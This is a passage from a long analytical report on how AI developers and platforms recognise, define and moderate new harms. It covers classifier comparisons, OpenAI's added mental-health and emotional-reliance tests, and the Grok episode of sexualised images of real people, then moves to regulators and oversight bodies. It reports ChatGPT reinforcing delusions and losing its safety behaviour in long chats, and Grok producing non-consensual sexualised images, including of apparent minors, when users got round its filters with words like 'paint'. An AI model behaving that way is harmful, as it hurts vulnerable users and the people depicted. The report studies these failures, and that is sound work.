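Neither safety model did better overall than its general counterpart. Shieldstral found nearly all the harmful posts, but it flagged a third of all posts, with about 13 false alarms for each correct flag. The random sample contained only about 27 harmful posts, so the recall figures are rough, but the difference between flagging 34% of posts and flagging 10% is far too large to be due to chance.

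Safety models may over-flag because they tend to learn from data in which harm is common. More than half of Roblox Guard's training examples were violations, compared with about one in 37 on Bluesky. Two models, neither of them gpt-oss-safeguard, are too few to reject the whole approach. But before paying for a safety model, a company should compare it with a good general model on its own traffic.

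The general models did well when given a detailed policy. Gemini 3.5 found 67% of the harmful posts in the random sample, with a precision of 55%. Bluesky's existing moderation made no false alarms but found only 12%. When Majumdar and colleagues gave models only the names and definitions of the categories, the models flagged far more posts than people did. Adding detailed rules about scope and exceptions roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%.

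This can be consistent with the *SafePyramid* results, in which exceptions caused many problems, because the tasks were different. Models in the Bluesky test had to choose a label for a post, but did not have to list every rule it broke. Adding an exception can also prevent many false alarms even if the model sometimes misapplies it.

Majumdar and colleagues also tried giving the models past decisions instead of detailed rules. The best results were about as good, with an F1 of 0.59 for Gemini 3.5 compared with 0.60 for detailed rules. But this cost 2.7 times as much because the model had to process all the example posts each time. CaseLaw avoids much of that cost by searching for similar cases and counting their votes.

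### Which delays get shorter

A policy-adaptive classifier saves the most time in building a detector. Even with its Few-Shot Learner, Meta took about six weeks to automate a new rule, whereas a policy-adaptive classifier can apply a rule the day someone writes it. But its detection may be unreliable, as SingGuard's 57% on newly banned content shows. Someone still has to label enough real examples to measure how much the classifier misses, though testing may need only hundreds of examples where training needs thousands. Majumdar and colleagues leave open how well models would handle changing policies on a live platform.

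Defining the harm can also go faster. A policy writer can run a draft rule on yesterday's messages and see within hours what it would flag, whereas YouTube's tests of draft guidelines on moderators can take a few months. The model's output can show that a rule is ambiguous, as with the workshop script, but people have to decide what the rule should mean, and they often disagree. Two of the Bluesky researchers judged posts that two models had labeled differently, and they agreed only modestly about which model had made the better decision.

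The method does very little to help a company notice a new harm, because someone has to know about the harm before writing a rule against it. CaseLaw's queue of unfamiliar posts might help reviewers notice some new harms, but Lu and colleagues did not test this.

A better-written rule also can't give the classifier information it doesn't have, such as the links between accounts in a covert network or whether the Scottish councillor really said those words. The gpt-oss-safeguard models process only text, so they could not have recognised the Christchurch livestream.

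## Which new harms have AI developers had to add?

In 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its protections against suicide and self-harm did not do enough for people who were losing touch with reality or becoming dependent on ChatGPT. That October it added both problems to its standard safety tests. Two months later, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began making huge numbers of sexualised images of real people. xAI's policies already banned such images, but its guardrails did not stop Grok from producing them.

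### The gap in OpenAI's protections

Since early 2023, OpenAI had trained its models not to give instructions for self-harm and to respond supportively to people who said they wanted to hurt themselves. Classifiers blocked replies that went against this training. In June 2025 The New York Times reported on people whose long conversations with ChatGPT had drawn them into delusions. On August 26 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide in April, sued the company in *Raine v. OpenAI*.

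In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published the same day, OpenAI refers to "recent heartbreaking cases" and admits two weaknesses in its protections. Both were problems with enforcing rules it already had. Safety training could weaken in long conversations, so ChatGPT might suggest a crisis line at first but many messages later give an answer it should have withheld. The classifiers had also failed to block some content because they rated it as less serious than it was, and OpenAI was adjusting their thresholds.

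OpenAI also described a risk that its early protections had not been designed for. Someone who has gone two nights without sleep might cheerfully tell ChatGPT that they are invincible and can drive 24 hours a day, without mentioning self-harm or asking for anything forbidden. OpenAI said that ChatGPT might miss the danger or treat the message as playful, and could reinforce the belief by asking curious questions about it.

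### Two new categories

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), from October 27, sets out the five steps the company followed:

1. Map the different types of harm.
2. Start measuring them, using tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Check the definitions and policies with outside experts.
4. Train the model further and change the product.
5. Measure again, and repeat the work where necessary.

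OpenAI staff wrote a detailed guide, which the company calls a taxonomy, for each kind of conversation. Each guide describes the warning signs and good and bad replies. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped, for example by writing ideal answers and rating replies.

The mental-health category covers signs of psychosis, mania and isolated delusions. OpenAI started with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. Its work on suicide already covered the most acute form of depression. The emotional-reliance category covers signs that a user is becoming exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations.

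Unlike a ban on malware, rules for these categories have to govern how the model replies. A user who writes that they would rather talk to an AI than to people has broken no rule, and blocking the message would leave a lonely person without an answer. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT thanks the user, explains that it can't replace real people, and asks what makes these conversations easier. When another user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, ChatGPT tells them plainly that no aircraft can do that, then suggests calming exercises and people they could contact.

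OpenAI put the retrained model into ChatGPT on October 3, more than three weeks before it announced the new categories. It also began moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones and reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

### How many people are affected?

OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For every 100 million weekly users, that is 70,000 people in the first group and 150,000 in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so the figures can't be added together.

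The estimated shares of messages are lower still, at 0.01% for psychosis or mania and 0.03% for attachment. At such low rates, false alarms can greatly inflate the estimates, and OpenAI says its figures may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also don't measure how many people ChatGPT has harmed, because they include anyone showing signs of distress, and many of those people would have been unwell without it.

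### What the test scores show

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds the two new tests to 11 existing ones, on subjects such as extremism and threats. An AI model grades each reply. The table compares the October model with the August version of GPT-5, except in the last column, where clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o. A "poor reply" is one that falls short of the behaviour OpenAI wants or that the clinicians judged undesirable.

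| Category | Automated test score, August to October | Fall in poor replies on that test | Estimated fall in live conversations | Fall according to clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | 80% | 42% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |

For suicide and self-harm, the three measures of improvement roughly agree. For the new categories, the automated test shows about twice the improvement that clinicians found. Using GPT-4o as a baseline makes the gap more puzzling. OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies, so comparing the October model with GPT-4o should have shown a larger improvement.

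A likely reason is that OpenAI used its written guides both to train the model and to track its performance. The automated grader therefore scores the model on behaviour it was trained to produce, while a clinician may want something else. The clinicians may also have seen harder conversations, and the published figures don't show how much each explanation contributes.

The starting scores of 27% and 50% are also low because OpenAI built the new tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. When a model is retested only on cases it failed, its score will usually rise even if the model hasn't improved, because some of the failures were due to chance. This effect could account for some of the rise from 27% to 92%, but not all of it. OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

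Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. If they had each labeled half of the replies desirable at random, they would have agreed 50% of the time, so 71–77% is about halfway between chance and full agreement. A score of 97% therefore means that the replies nearly always fit one company's definition of a good answer, not that 97% of them would satisfy every qualified reader.

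Scores like these are good evidence that the model changed a great deal in the direction OpenAI intended, but not that the direction was right. If the guide recommended the wrong response to mania, a model could follow it perfectly and still make people worse. Checking the guide itself would take independent clinicians with their own definitions, or a study of what happened to users afterwards.

OpenAI said it would run both tests on future models as part of its standard set, so later system cards should include the scores. It also expects the tests and definitions to change. Later scores will be comparable with the 92% and 97% only if OpenAI keeps the same test or also runs the older model on the new test, as it did here with the August version.

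### How Grok came to undress people

xAI added image tools to Grok in stages. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) dates the first to August 2024. From about April 2025, people on the social network X, a sister company of xAI, could tell the @Grok account to edit an image, and in a public thread the result was public too. In July 2025 a new model became better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On December 23 and 24, xAI introduced an "Edit Image" button for pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted.

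The companies told the commissioner that they began investigating on December 28, when they learned that people were using Grok to make sexual images of others without consent. That day the @Grok account posted an apology for an image of two girls, apparently aged 12 to 16, in sexualised clothing. December 28 is the earliest firm date for the harm, but it probably began earlier, because the account had been able to edit photos for about eight months.

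On December 31, Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and interest surged, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026). Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from December 31 to January 8, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

### How many of the images were sexualised?

Three groups examined samples: Conger and colleagues, writing for The New York Times; the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit; and AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit that published *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

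| Source | Sample | Dates of the images | Finding | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal attire | None |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised images of men, women or children | 3 million |

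The two totals differ mainly because Conger and colleagues counted only women and aimed for a cautious figure, while CCDH counted anyone in a sexual position, in underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. CCDH's definition would include Musk's picture of himself. Neither group could check whether the person in an image had agreed to it, so 3 million is an estimate of sexualised images, not victims.

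Even if only one in ten of the 1.8 million images were non-consensual, that would be 180,000 images. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023.

CCDH's estimate for children is less precise. It found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and projected a total of more than 23,000. With so few in the sample, the true total could be anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000, even if CCDH judged every image correctly.

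### The restrictions of January 2026

On January 8, X limited image creation by the Grok account to paying users. On January 14, it announced measures to stop the account from editing "images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis", including for paying users. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reports that X also blocked users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok altogether.

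The limits were incomplete from the start. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now ignored most requests to put women in bikinis but still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The limits also didn't cover Grok's own app and website, where people could make sexual images in private. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted reports that the app was still undressing real people in images.

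When AI Forensics sampled Grok's output again on January 13 and 14, close to 10% of images showed people in minimal attire, down from 53%, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. Most of that drop therefore came before or just as X announced its stricter limits. The paywall may have caused much of it, although X may also have made technical changes before announcing them.

### What Grok still produced in February and March

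Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) ran the best test of the restrictions in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. They collected about two million public conversations with Grok on X between February 19 and March 27, and could analyse 50,041 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these as sexualised edits of real people that a user had requested. A human then checked every flagged conversation and confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of those analysed. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without them, the share is still 2.94%.

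The difference between CCDH's 65% and Fontana and colleagues' 3% doesn't show that sexualised images became less common, because CCDH counted any sexualised image, while the 3% covers only those where someone had explicitly asked Grok to sexualise a real person. Fontana and colleagues also could not retrieve the images from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the users had deleted them. Some of those were probably violations, which would make 3% slightly too low. The study doesn't give a refusal rate, because it left out conversations in which Grok made no image.

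The requests help explain why filters miss this harm. Only a fifth of the conversations consisted of a single request, and three-quarters combined two or more kinds of change. One user might ask Grok to open two shirt buttons, then change the pose, then make the fabric wet. Others attached a picture of a costume and asked Grok to put it on the person in another photo. A filter that checks only the text "put her in this outfit" can't distinguish a wedding dress from a bunny suit. It needs both pictures and the earlier messages.

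Better access to context would not remove every error. The AI model that Fontana and colleagues used had the text and images of each conversation, but human reviewers still rejected 42% of its flags. The reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other, for example about whether a picture was intimate or whether it showed a real person.

Looking at accounts would have been easier. The 1,526 confirmed conversations came from 839 users, and the 170 who made more than one such image accounted for 56% of the conversations. Nine users accounted for a fifth, or about 34 conversations each. X could have prevented those by suspending nine accounts, though their owners could have opened new ones.

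About 81% of the people targeted appeared to be women. The study's AI model classed 23% as private individuals, but this figure is rough because the model matched human judgments of people's public roles only 52% of the time.

In June, a WIRED investigation found that Grok was still hosting explicit deepfakes of famous women. xAI removed the links WIRED had uncovered, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026).

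### A known harm with a weak guardrail

The harm was not new, as Twitter (now X) had applied its rule on intimate images to deepfakes in February 2018. The companies told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the images of December 2025 "violated their policies". In July 2026 xAI sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he had broken its terms of service by using Grok to make child sexual abuse material (Geo News, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'*, 2026).

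One part of the definition did need work, because X's zero tolerance for "non-consensual nudity" didn't cover images in which Grok had put a woman in a bikini. The January 14 limit on revealing clothing closed some of that gap, but its wording still allowed the leotards, and any list of garments will miss some. A rule against sexualising a real person without consent would cover all these cases, but a reviewer would have to judge what counts as sexualising.

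The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words such as "paint" and "floss". Some users did this, but Kapoor reports that simple prompts such as "remove her clothes" also worked, so the safeguards had a more basic problem than evasion. On January 3, Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, quoted a post by Grok that described "lapses in safeguards", though a chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew.

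Making a fake nude used to require finding a tool, uploading a photo, generating the image in private and then posting it somewhere. Grok was a new kind of product because, as Fontana and colleagues point out, it combined all of these steps in one public reply. X's rule for people who upload images now also had to cover a system that made them. Users had been asking for fake nudes of this kind since 2017, so xAI could have tested the obvious requests before it introduced the edit button.

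In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, alleging that it deliberately gave Grok weaker safeguards to attract users (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*). No court has ruled on the allegation. If the states are right, a better taxonomy or classifier would not have helped, because the company would have chosen not to use it.

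### The investigations

In findings published on June 11, 2026, Canada's privacy commissioner concluded that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law because they had no valid consent from the people in the images. He also concluded that a reasonable person would consider the practice inappropriate. The companies argued that users "bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially.

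The commissioner accepted that the companies had since added several layers of safeguards, but found that they had not shown how well these worked. He left the case unresolved. X reported that by March 6 it had removed 126 posts after complaints from users in Canada. xAI could not give a figure for its own app and website because it had no reliable way to count. The American Bazaar (2026) reports that xAI promised to look for such content itself instead of waiting for complaints. The commissioner can't fine the companies or force them to change.

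Ofcom, Britain's regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026 and opened a formal investigation a week later. In February it determined that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case and announced an audit in which its researchers would test X and Grok with their own accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom has not reached a decision, but it can fine companies up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

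Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) lists the case as still open at its last update, on October 14. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate image abuse and child sexual abuse material. For now, it has stopped assessing X's duties to protect children from harmful content, after X fixed a fault that had let some unverified accounts see pornography. That fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom planned another update before the end of the year.

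The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, and a separate EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in early December 2026. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or needs to enforce the ones it has. For Grok, enforcement seems more urgent, because the worst images were already illegal in many countries and X's own policies prohibited them.

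### Do published taxonomies cover these harms?

The 11 harm categories in the BELLS-O comparison are weapons (such as chemical and nuclear), cyber attacks, harm to minors, harmful manipulation, hate speech, illegal activities, integrity and quality, physical harm, privacy, self-harm, and sexual content. Waibl and colleagues define sexual content to include "non-consensual intimate material", which covers the Grok images. But a filter that did well in the comparison might still have missed them, because the test messages are text and many of the requests to Grok were harmless without the photograph.

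BELLS-O has no category for emotional reliance or delusions. The closest categories to emotional reliance are self-harm, which covers suicide, eating disorders and self-injury, and harmful manipulation, which covers scams and psychological manipulation. But someone who talks only to a chatbot may not be in danger of self-harm, and may not be being manipulated by anyone. Because delusions aren't covered, a filter could detect 96% of the harmful messages in BELLS-O and still miss every user who believes they are invincible.

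The omission follows from how Waibl and colleagues built their list. They took three categories from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and the others from a review of existing taxonomies, so they were likely to omit any harm that earlier authors had omitted. The lack of borderline cases also matters, because a message such as "you're the only one who understands me" is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless.

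Adding an "emotional reliance" category to a conventional filter would not help much. The filter would need weeks of conversation to distinguish a friendly remark from a growing dependence. It would also need a better response than blocking the message, such as adding an instruction that steers the model's reply. A company that builds a companion app on someone else's model should therefore check whether the model's training covers this harm, because the filter it buys probably doesn't cover it.

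### The four dates

| | ChatGPT: mental-health emergencies and emotional reliance | Grok: sexualised images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| First documented harm | June 2025 or earlier | December 28, 2025 or earlier |
| Specific rule | October 2025 | Already banned; limit on revealing clothing added January 14, 2026 |
| Reliable detection | Unknown; retrained model in use from October 3, 2025 | Unknown; about 3% of image conversations still broke the rule in February and March 2026 |
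| Measured fall in the harm | October 27, 2025, by OpenAI's own estimate | January 13–14, 2026, by AI Forensics |

OpenAI took about four months from the first of these dates to the second, and X took 17 days to tighten an existing rule. Both were fast compared with the platform cases, but X's speed is less impressive because Grok had made millions of images by then.

Both cases also include a measured fall with a known date, which most of the platform cases lack. OpenAI could estimate the fall because it can analyse ChatGPT conversations, but outsiders can't check its figures. AI Forensics could measure the fall for Grok because Grok posted its images in public. Neither kind of measurement exists for Grok's own app and website, where the images are private.

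## Who decides that something is a new harm?

OpenAI decided in 2025 to add emotional reliance on a chatbot to its standard safety tests. It consulted clinicians, but no law required the new category and nobody outside the company had to approve it. Platforms created most of their harm categories in much the same way. Outside reviewers, expert advisers, governments and industry bodies now have some influence, but most of them can only advise, or they act years later.

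### Inside Facebook's policy meeting

Facebook's *Content Standards Forum* (2018) contains the first minutes the company published from the meetings where staff discussed changes to its content policy. The forum met every two weeks and included people from legal, safety, cybersecurity, communications, product and government-relations teams, among others.

A proposal normally came before the forum twice. The first time, policy staff gave a "heads up", a short presentation of a problem they planned to work on. They might raise it because outsiders had complained, people were using language in a new way, or the staff who ran moderation had found a gap in the rules. The policy staff then set up working groups, consulted outside experts and returned to the forum with several options and a recommendation.

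On November 13, 2018, Facebook's policy staff recommended rule changes to address fake engagement. The spam rule covered only commercial spam, and the rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) was also narrow. Staff wanted to extend the spam rule to non-commercial posts and add a category called "coordinated inauthentic engagement", with penalties that depended on how serious the deception was. The alternative was to leave both rules unchanged.

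Facebook's policy staff had held several internal meetings, set up a working group from six teams and consulted six outside experts, who disagreed. Some advised Facebook to stick to commercial spam, because inauthentic human behaviour is much harder to define. Others said that past reluctance to count political spam as spam had allowed it to grow. The staff listed the drawbacks of their proposal, including more wrongful removals and the risk that "spam" would become a catch-all.

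One participant asked about a recent example of those drawbacks in India, where a spam classifier had disabled the accounts of journalists who kept re-sharing their own articles. Facebook had linked the sites hosting the articles to low-quality content or ad farms. The presenters admitted that the company's standard classifiers did not reflect how people in India use the internet.

Another participant asked how a secret group in Sweden that had coordinated the sharing of political posts differed from a party holding a private conference call with its social media managers. The presenters replied that removal might not be the right response, and that they still had to work out which behaviours they wanted to change.

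They then said they would consider the recommendation passed unless anyone objected, and the minutes record no objection. Writing the precise policy language was a next step, so the forum approved the category before anyone had defined it. Eleven months later, Facebook's October 2019 update included milder penalties for fake engagement that did not rely mainly on fake accounts. These penalties probably came from the proposal.

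People at the meeting asked hard questions, and the staff who would have to enforce the rule took part. But everyone there worked for Facebook, and a proposal passed by default. Some participants dealt with governments as part of their jobs, which gave them useful local knowledge but also a reason to avoid rules that would anger politicians.

### YouTube's process

YouTube tests a draft rule on real videos before its executives approve it. Analysts on its Intelligence Desk look for new trends, such as dangerous challenges, ideally before they become widespread. Policy staff then estimate how common the harm is and watch dozens or hundreds of videos to see which ones each possible wording would remove. According to YouTube, a group of executives reviews the preferred draft, and top leaders, including the chief executive, give final approval. If teams keep disagreeing about which videos the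 rule should cover, the draft goes back for more work.

YouTube's process may look more careful than Facebook's only because YouTube described how its system is supposed to work, while Facebook published a record of one actual meeting. Minutes from YouTube might also show executives approving a rule before staff had settled its wording.

Company staff can see what people are posting and can act quickly, which gives them a large advantage over everyone else who might decide. When people damaged phone masts in Britain because of claims that 5G had spread COVID-19, YouTube could ban those claims without waiting for a legislature. The main objection to letting company staff decide is that the company has a financial interest in the outcome. A strict rule may drive away users or advertisers, while the people a lax rule would harm have no say in the decision.

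A company can also change a category with very little explanation. Meta announced a new definition of "Violence Inducing Entities" in the last lines of its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). It would now remove QAnon and Antifa content that also contained signs of a threat. Meta did not say there which options it had considered or whom it had consulted.

### What the Oversight Board can bind

The Oversight Board can overrule Meta's decisions on individual posts, but it can only recommend changes to Meta's rules. It takes cases from Meta and from users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals. Its decision on whether a post stays up is binding unless carrying it out could break the law, according to the Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024). Meta has to respond publicly to its policy recommendations. In the deepfake cases of September 2026,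 the Board could therefore order Meta to take down two videos but could only ask it to widen the rules.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision. Board members serve fixed terms. These protections matter because the Board's usefulness depends on its willingness to rule against Meta.

The Oversight Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, published in December 2025, reports that Meta had implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Meta gives a figure of 80%, but it counts recommendations that it has committed to "implementing or exploring the feasibility of implementing". Meta can still reject a recommendation after exploring its feasibility, as it did with one to let users appeal automated nudity removals to a human.

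The word "implemented" can also cover different results. The Oversight Board's *Tracking the Implementation of Our Recommendations* lists seven grades for Meta's responses to the Board's recommendations, including one for changes that Meta has demonstrated with published information, one for changes that Meta reports but has not published evidence for, and one for recommendations that Meta has "omitted, declined or reframed".

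Recommendations to change a rule seem to take longer than others. The appendix to Meta's report on the Board for the second half of 2025 sorts 89 recommendations by type and status:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 |

Only 6 of the 43 policy recommendations were complete, compared with half of those on transparency, which suggests that Meta finds it easier to publish information than to rewrite a rule. The table covers 89 of the 326 recommendations that Meta had answered, according to the *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026). Meta had presumably settled most of the others earlier, so the table is little guide to its overall record.

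A percentage also counts every recommendation equally. The Board examined cross-check, a programme that gives prominent users' posts an extra review before Meta removes them. Engadget's *Meta agrees to change VIP 'cross-check' program* reports that Meta accepted 26 of 32 recommendations at least in part. Meta refused a recommendation to publicly name the politicians and other powerful users in the programme. Outsiders would need those names to check whether the programme was fair.

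The Board has measured the effects of some of its recommendations. In a case about protests in Iran, it argued that a slogan against the country's supreme leader, literally "death to Khamenei", was political rhetoric and not a threat. Meta agreed to allow the slogan in the context of those protests, and the number of Instagram posts containing it rose by 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

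The Board usually responds after Meta has made the important decision. In its policy overhaul of January 2025, Meta dropped several restrictions on insults against gay people and women. The Board responded in April with 17 recommendations, according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). The Board had no power to delay the changes. It first reviewed how Meta disables accounts in the second half of 2025, about five years after it took its first cases.

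Even so, unlike Facebook's policy forum, the Board gives reasons in public and can rule against Meta without losing revenue. The Board's weakness is that Meta decided what it may review. The Board concedes that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like, and no other company has created a similar body. The Board's *Why Don't All Tech Companies Have Independent Oversight?* urges them to do so, although the Board is not a neutral judge of its own model.

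The EU has a different kind of outside review, in which users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, disagreed with platforms in 65% of the cases it decided on posts removed under restricted-goods rules. Users chose to dispute those removals, so 65% is not the platforms' general error rate. In most cases about suspended accounts, the platforms did not supply the content the centre needed to reach its own view.

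### Experts who advise but can't refuse

OpenAI drew the clinicians who worked on its mental-health categories from a network of nearly 300 people who have practised in 60 countries. These clinicians directly influenced the rules through their model answers and ratings. OpenAI also created a smaller council to advise it on well-being and AI, but the advice is not binding.

Carozza and Nossel (2025), in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, point out that OpenAI offers its products in more than 150 countries, but all members of the council except one Briton are based in North America. They think credible consultation requires broad representation, substantial funding, access to the company's data, protection for advisers' independence and a willingness to accept advice even when doing so costs the company money. Both are members of the Oversight Board, which Carozza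 co-chairs, so they are also defending their own institution.

Their criticism of the council's geography is fair, because what counts as a mental-health problem can depend on culture. Suppose a user writes that their dead grandmother gives them advice every night. In some families this is an ordinary part of mourning or religious practice, while in others it would be a reason to worry. A clinician who knows only one kind of family could write a guide that treats healthy people as ill. The wider clinician network reduces this risk for the guides, but the council still has a narrow view of what OpenAI should work on next.

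More diverse membership would not give the advisers any power, because a company that can dissolve its council can also ignore it. Carozza and Nossel recall that when Musk took over Twitter, he announced a diverse new body on content moderation, then dissolved the company's existing council two months later.

Experts are most useful for recognising harms that policy staff would miss, such as the early signs of mania in a cheerful message. They are less useful for deciding how much a company should interfere. A psychiatrist can estimate how many people a more cautious reply would protect, but has no special authority on how many healthy users it is acceptable to annoy. When experts disagree, as Facebook's six experts did about spam, the company's staff choose which ones to follow.

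### Laws that create a category

The first platform bans on sexual deepfakes came more than seven years before a US federal law against them. Reddit and Twitter acted in February 2018. The Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent, whether "authentic or synthetic" (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). Platforms then had another year to prepare for their own duties under the Act.

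Since May 19, 2026, a platform has had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies it knows about. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces this rule. Its chairman had sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X (FTC, 2026). JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026) reports that the agency also warned 12 "nudify" sites and that a violation can cost up to $53,088. In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests platforms had ignored.

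Under the Act, the person in the image starts the process, which avoids the difficulty of judging consent from an image. The duty covers services that primarily provide a forum for users' content, and services that publish, host or make available nonconsensual intimate images in the regular course of business. A general-purpose chatbot that makes a fake nude in a private conversation may fall into neither group, although a user who then publishes the image may be committing a crime.

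Legislators can also define a category of harm badly. Minnesota banned nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block the law as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, has no sympathy for such apps or for Grok's images of people in bathing suits, but considers the law ridiculously overbroad. He also argues that a badly drafted ban lets Musk pose as a defender of free speech. If the court agrees that the law is unconstitutional, Minnesota will have to start again, whereas a company can correct its own rule in an afternoon.

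In Britain, Parliament made it a crime to share intimate images without consent and left detection to Ofcom. In June 2025, Ofcom proposed that certain services use hash matching to find these images. As the problem grew, it fast-tracked the measure ahead of the rest of its package. Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) confirmed the measure on May 18, 2026, and it took effect on September 30. Even with the fast track, a detection rule for an existing crime took about 15 months from proposal to effect.

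Companies may use another method if they can show that it works equally well. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned that it could fine companies that fail to comply, and said it would consult by the end of the year on a 48-hour deadline for removals. By late October, it had contacted 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two adult sites (Ofcom, *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services*, 2026). Some services had responded by blocking British users.

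Ofcom recommends StopNCII, a database of hashes (digital fingerprints) of intimate images. A person creates the hash on their own device and submits only the hash, so the image never leaves their possession. Platforms can use the hash to block the image before anyone posts it, but only if the person has a copy to hash. Someone deepfaked by a former classmate usually won't have a copy until the image is already circulating.

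Some newer duties apply even when no regulator has named the harm. According to Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, certain services in Britain have been expected since November 2, 2026 to have a written crisis plan, though they don't have to publish it. A crisis here means a serious threat to public safety linked to a sharp rise in illegal or harmful content.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for "systemic risks" at least once a year, and before they launch a feature that is likely to affect those risks critically. The risks include the spread of illegal content, damage to elections and serious harm to users' mental well-being. Each platform has to identify the particular harms itself, and the European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if its assessment or response is inadequate.

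The EU's AI Act puts a similar duty on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Its code of practice lists four risks, including cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and companies that sign it agree to look for others. The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026.

A duty to look for risks suits new harms better than a list of banned content, because no legislature could have listed emotional reliance on chatbots in advance. But it returns the first decision about what counts as a harm to the company, which may prefer not to find a risk that is expensive to fix. It also gives the regulator considerable discretion. A government that can demand action against vague risks to elections could use that power against lawful criticism of itself.

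Legislators still have an authority that no company or advisory council has, because voters can remove them. Their rules apply to every company in scope, and a company's new owner can't drop them. Law therefore suits categories that most people already agree on, such as sexual images shared without consent, but it is a poor place to first try to define an unfamiliar harm.

### Shared taxonomies and content cartels

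Companies can also define harms together. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, publishes a taxonomy of hazards for testing AI models. The first full version, from December 2024, had 12 categories, including violent crimes, hate, privacy, and suicide and self-harm. Meta based the fixed taxonomy of its Llama Guard classifiers on an earlier version.

A shared list lets customers compare two models on the same test, and it saves small developers from writing their own definitions. But companies that adopt the list also adopt its gaps. Like the BELLS-O list, it had no category for emotional reliance or delusions.

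In *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), the legal scholar evelyn douek objected more broadly to platforms' growing cooperation on what to remove. Common standards can look like a principled consensus even if smaller companies have simply adopted the rules of the largest. Outsiders can't easily check the shared databases, and if a post is listed in one by mistake, every major platform may refuse to carry it.

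An error within Meta shows how this could happen. Reviewers mistakenly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to one of the company's databases of banned images, and Meta's software then removed the cartoon whenever anyone posted it. If Meta had shared that entry with ten other companies, their software could have removed the cartoon too.

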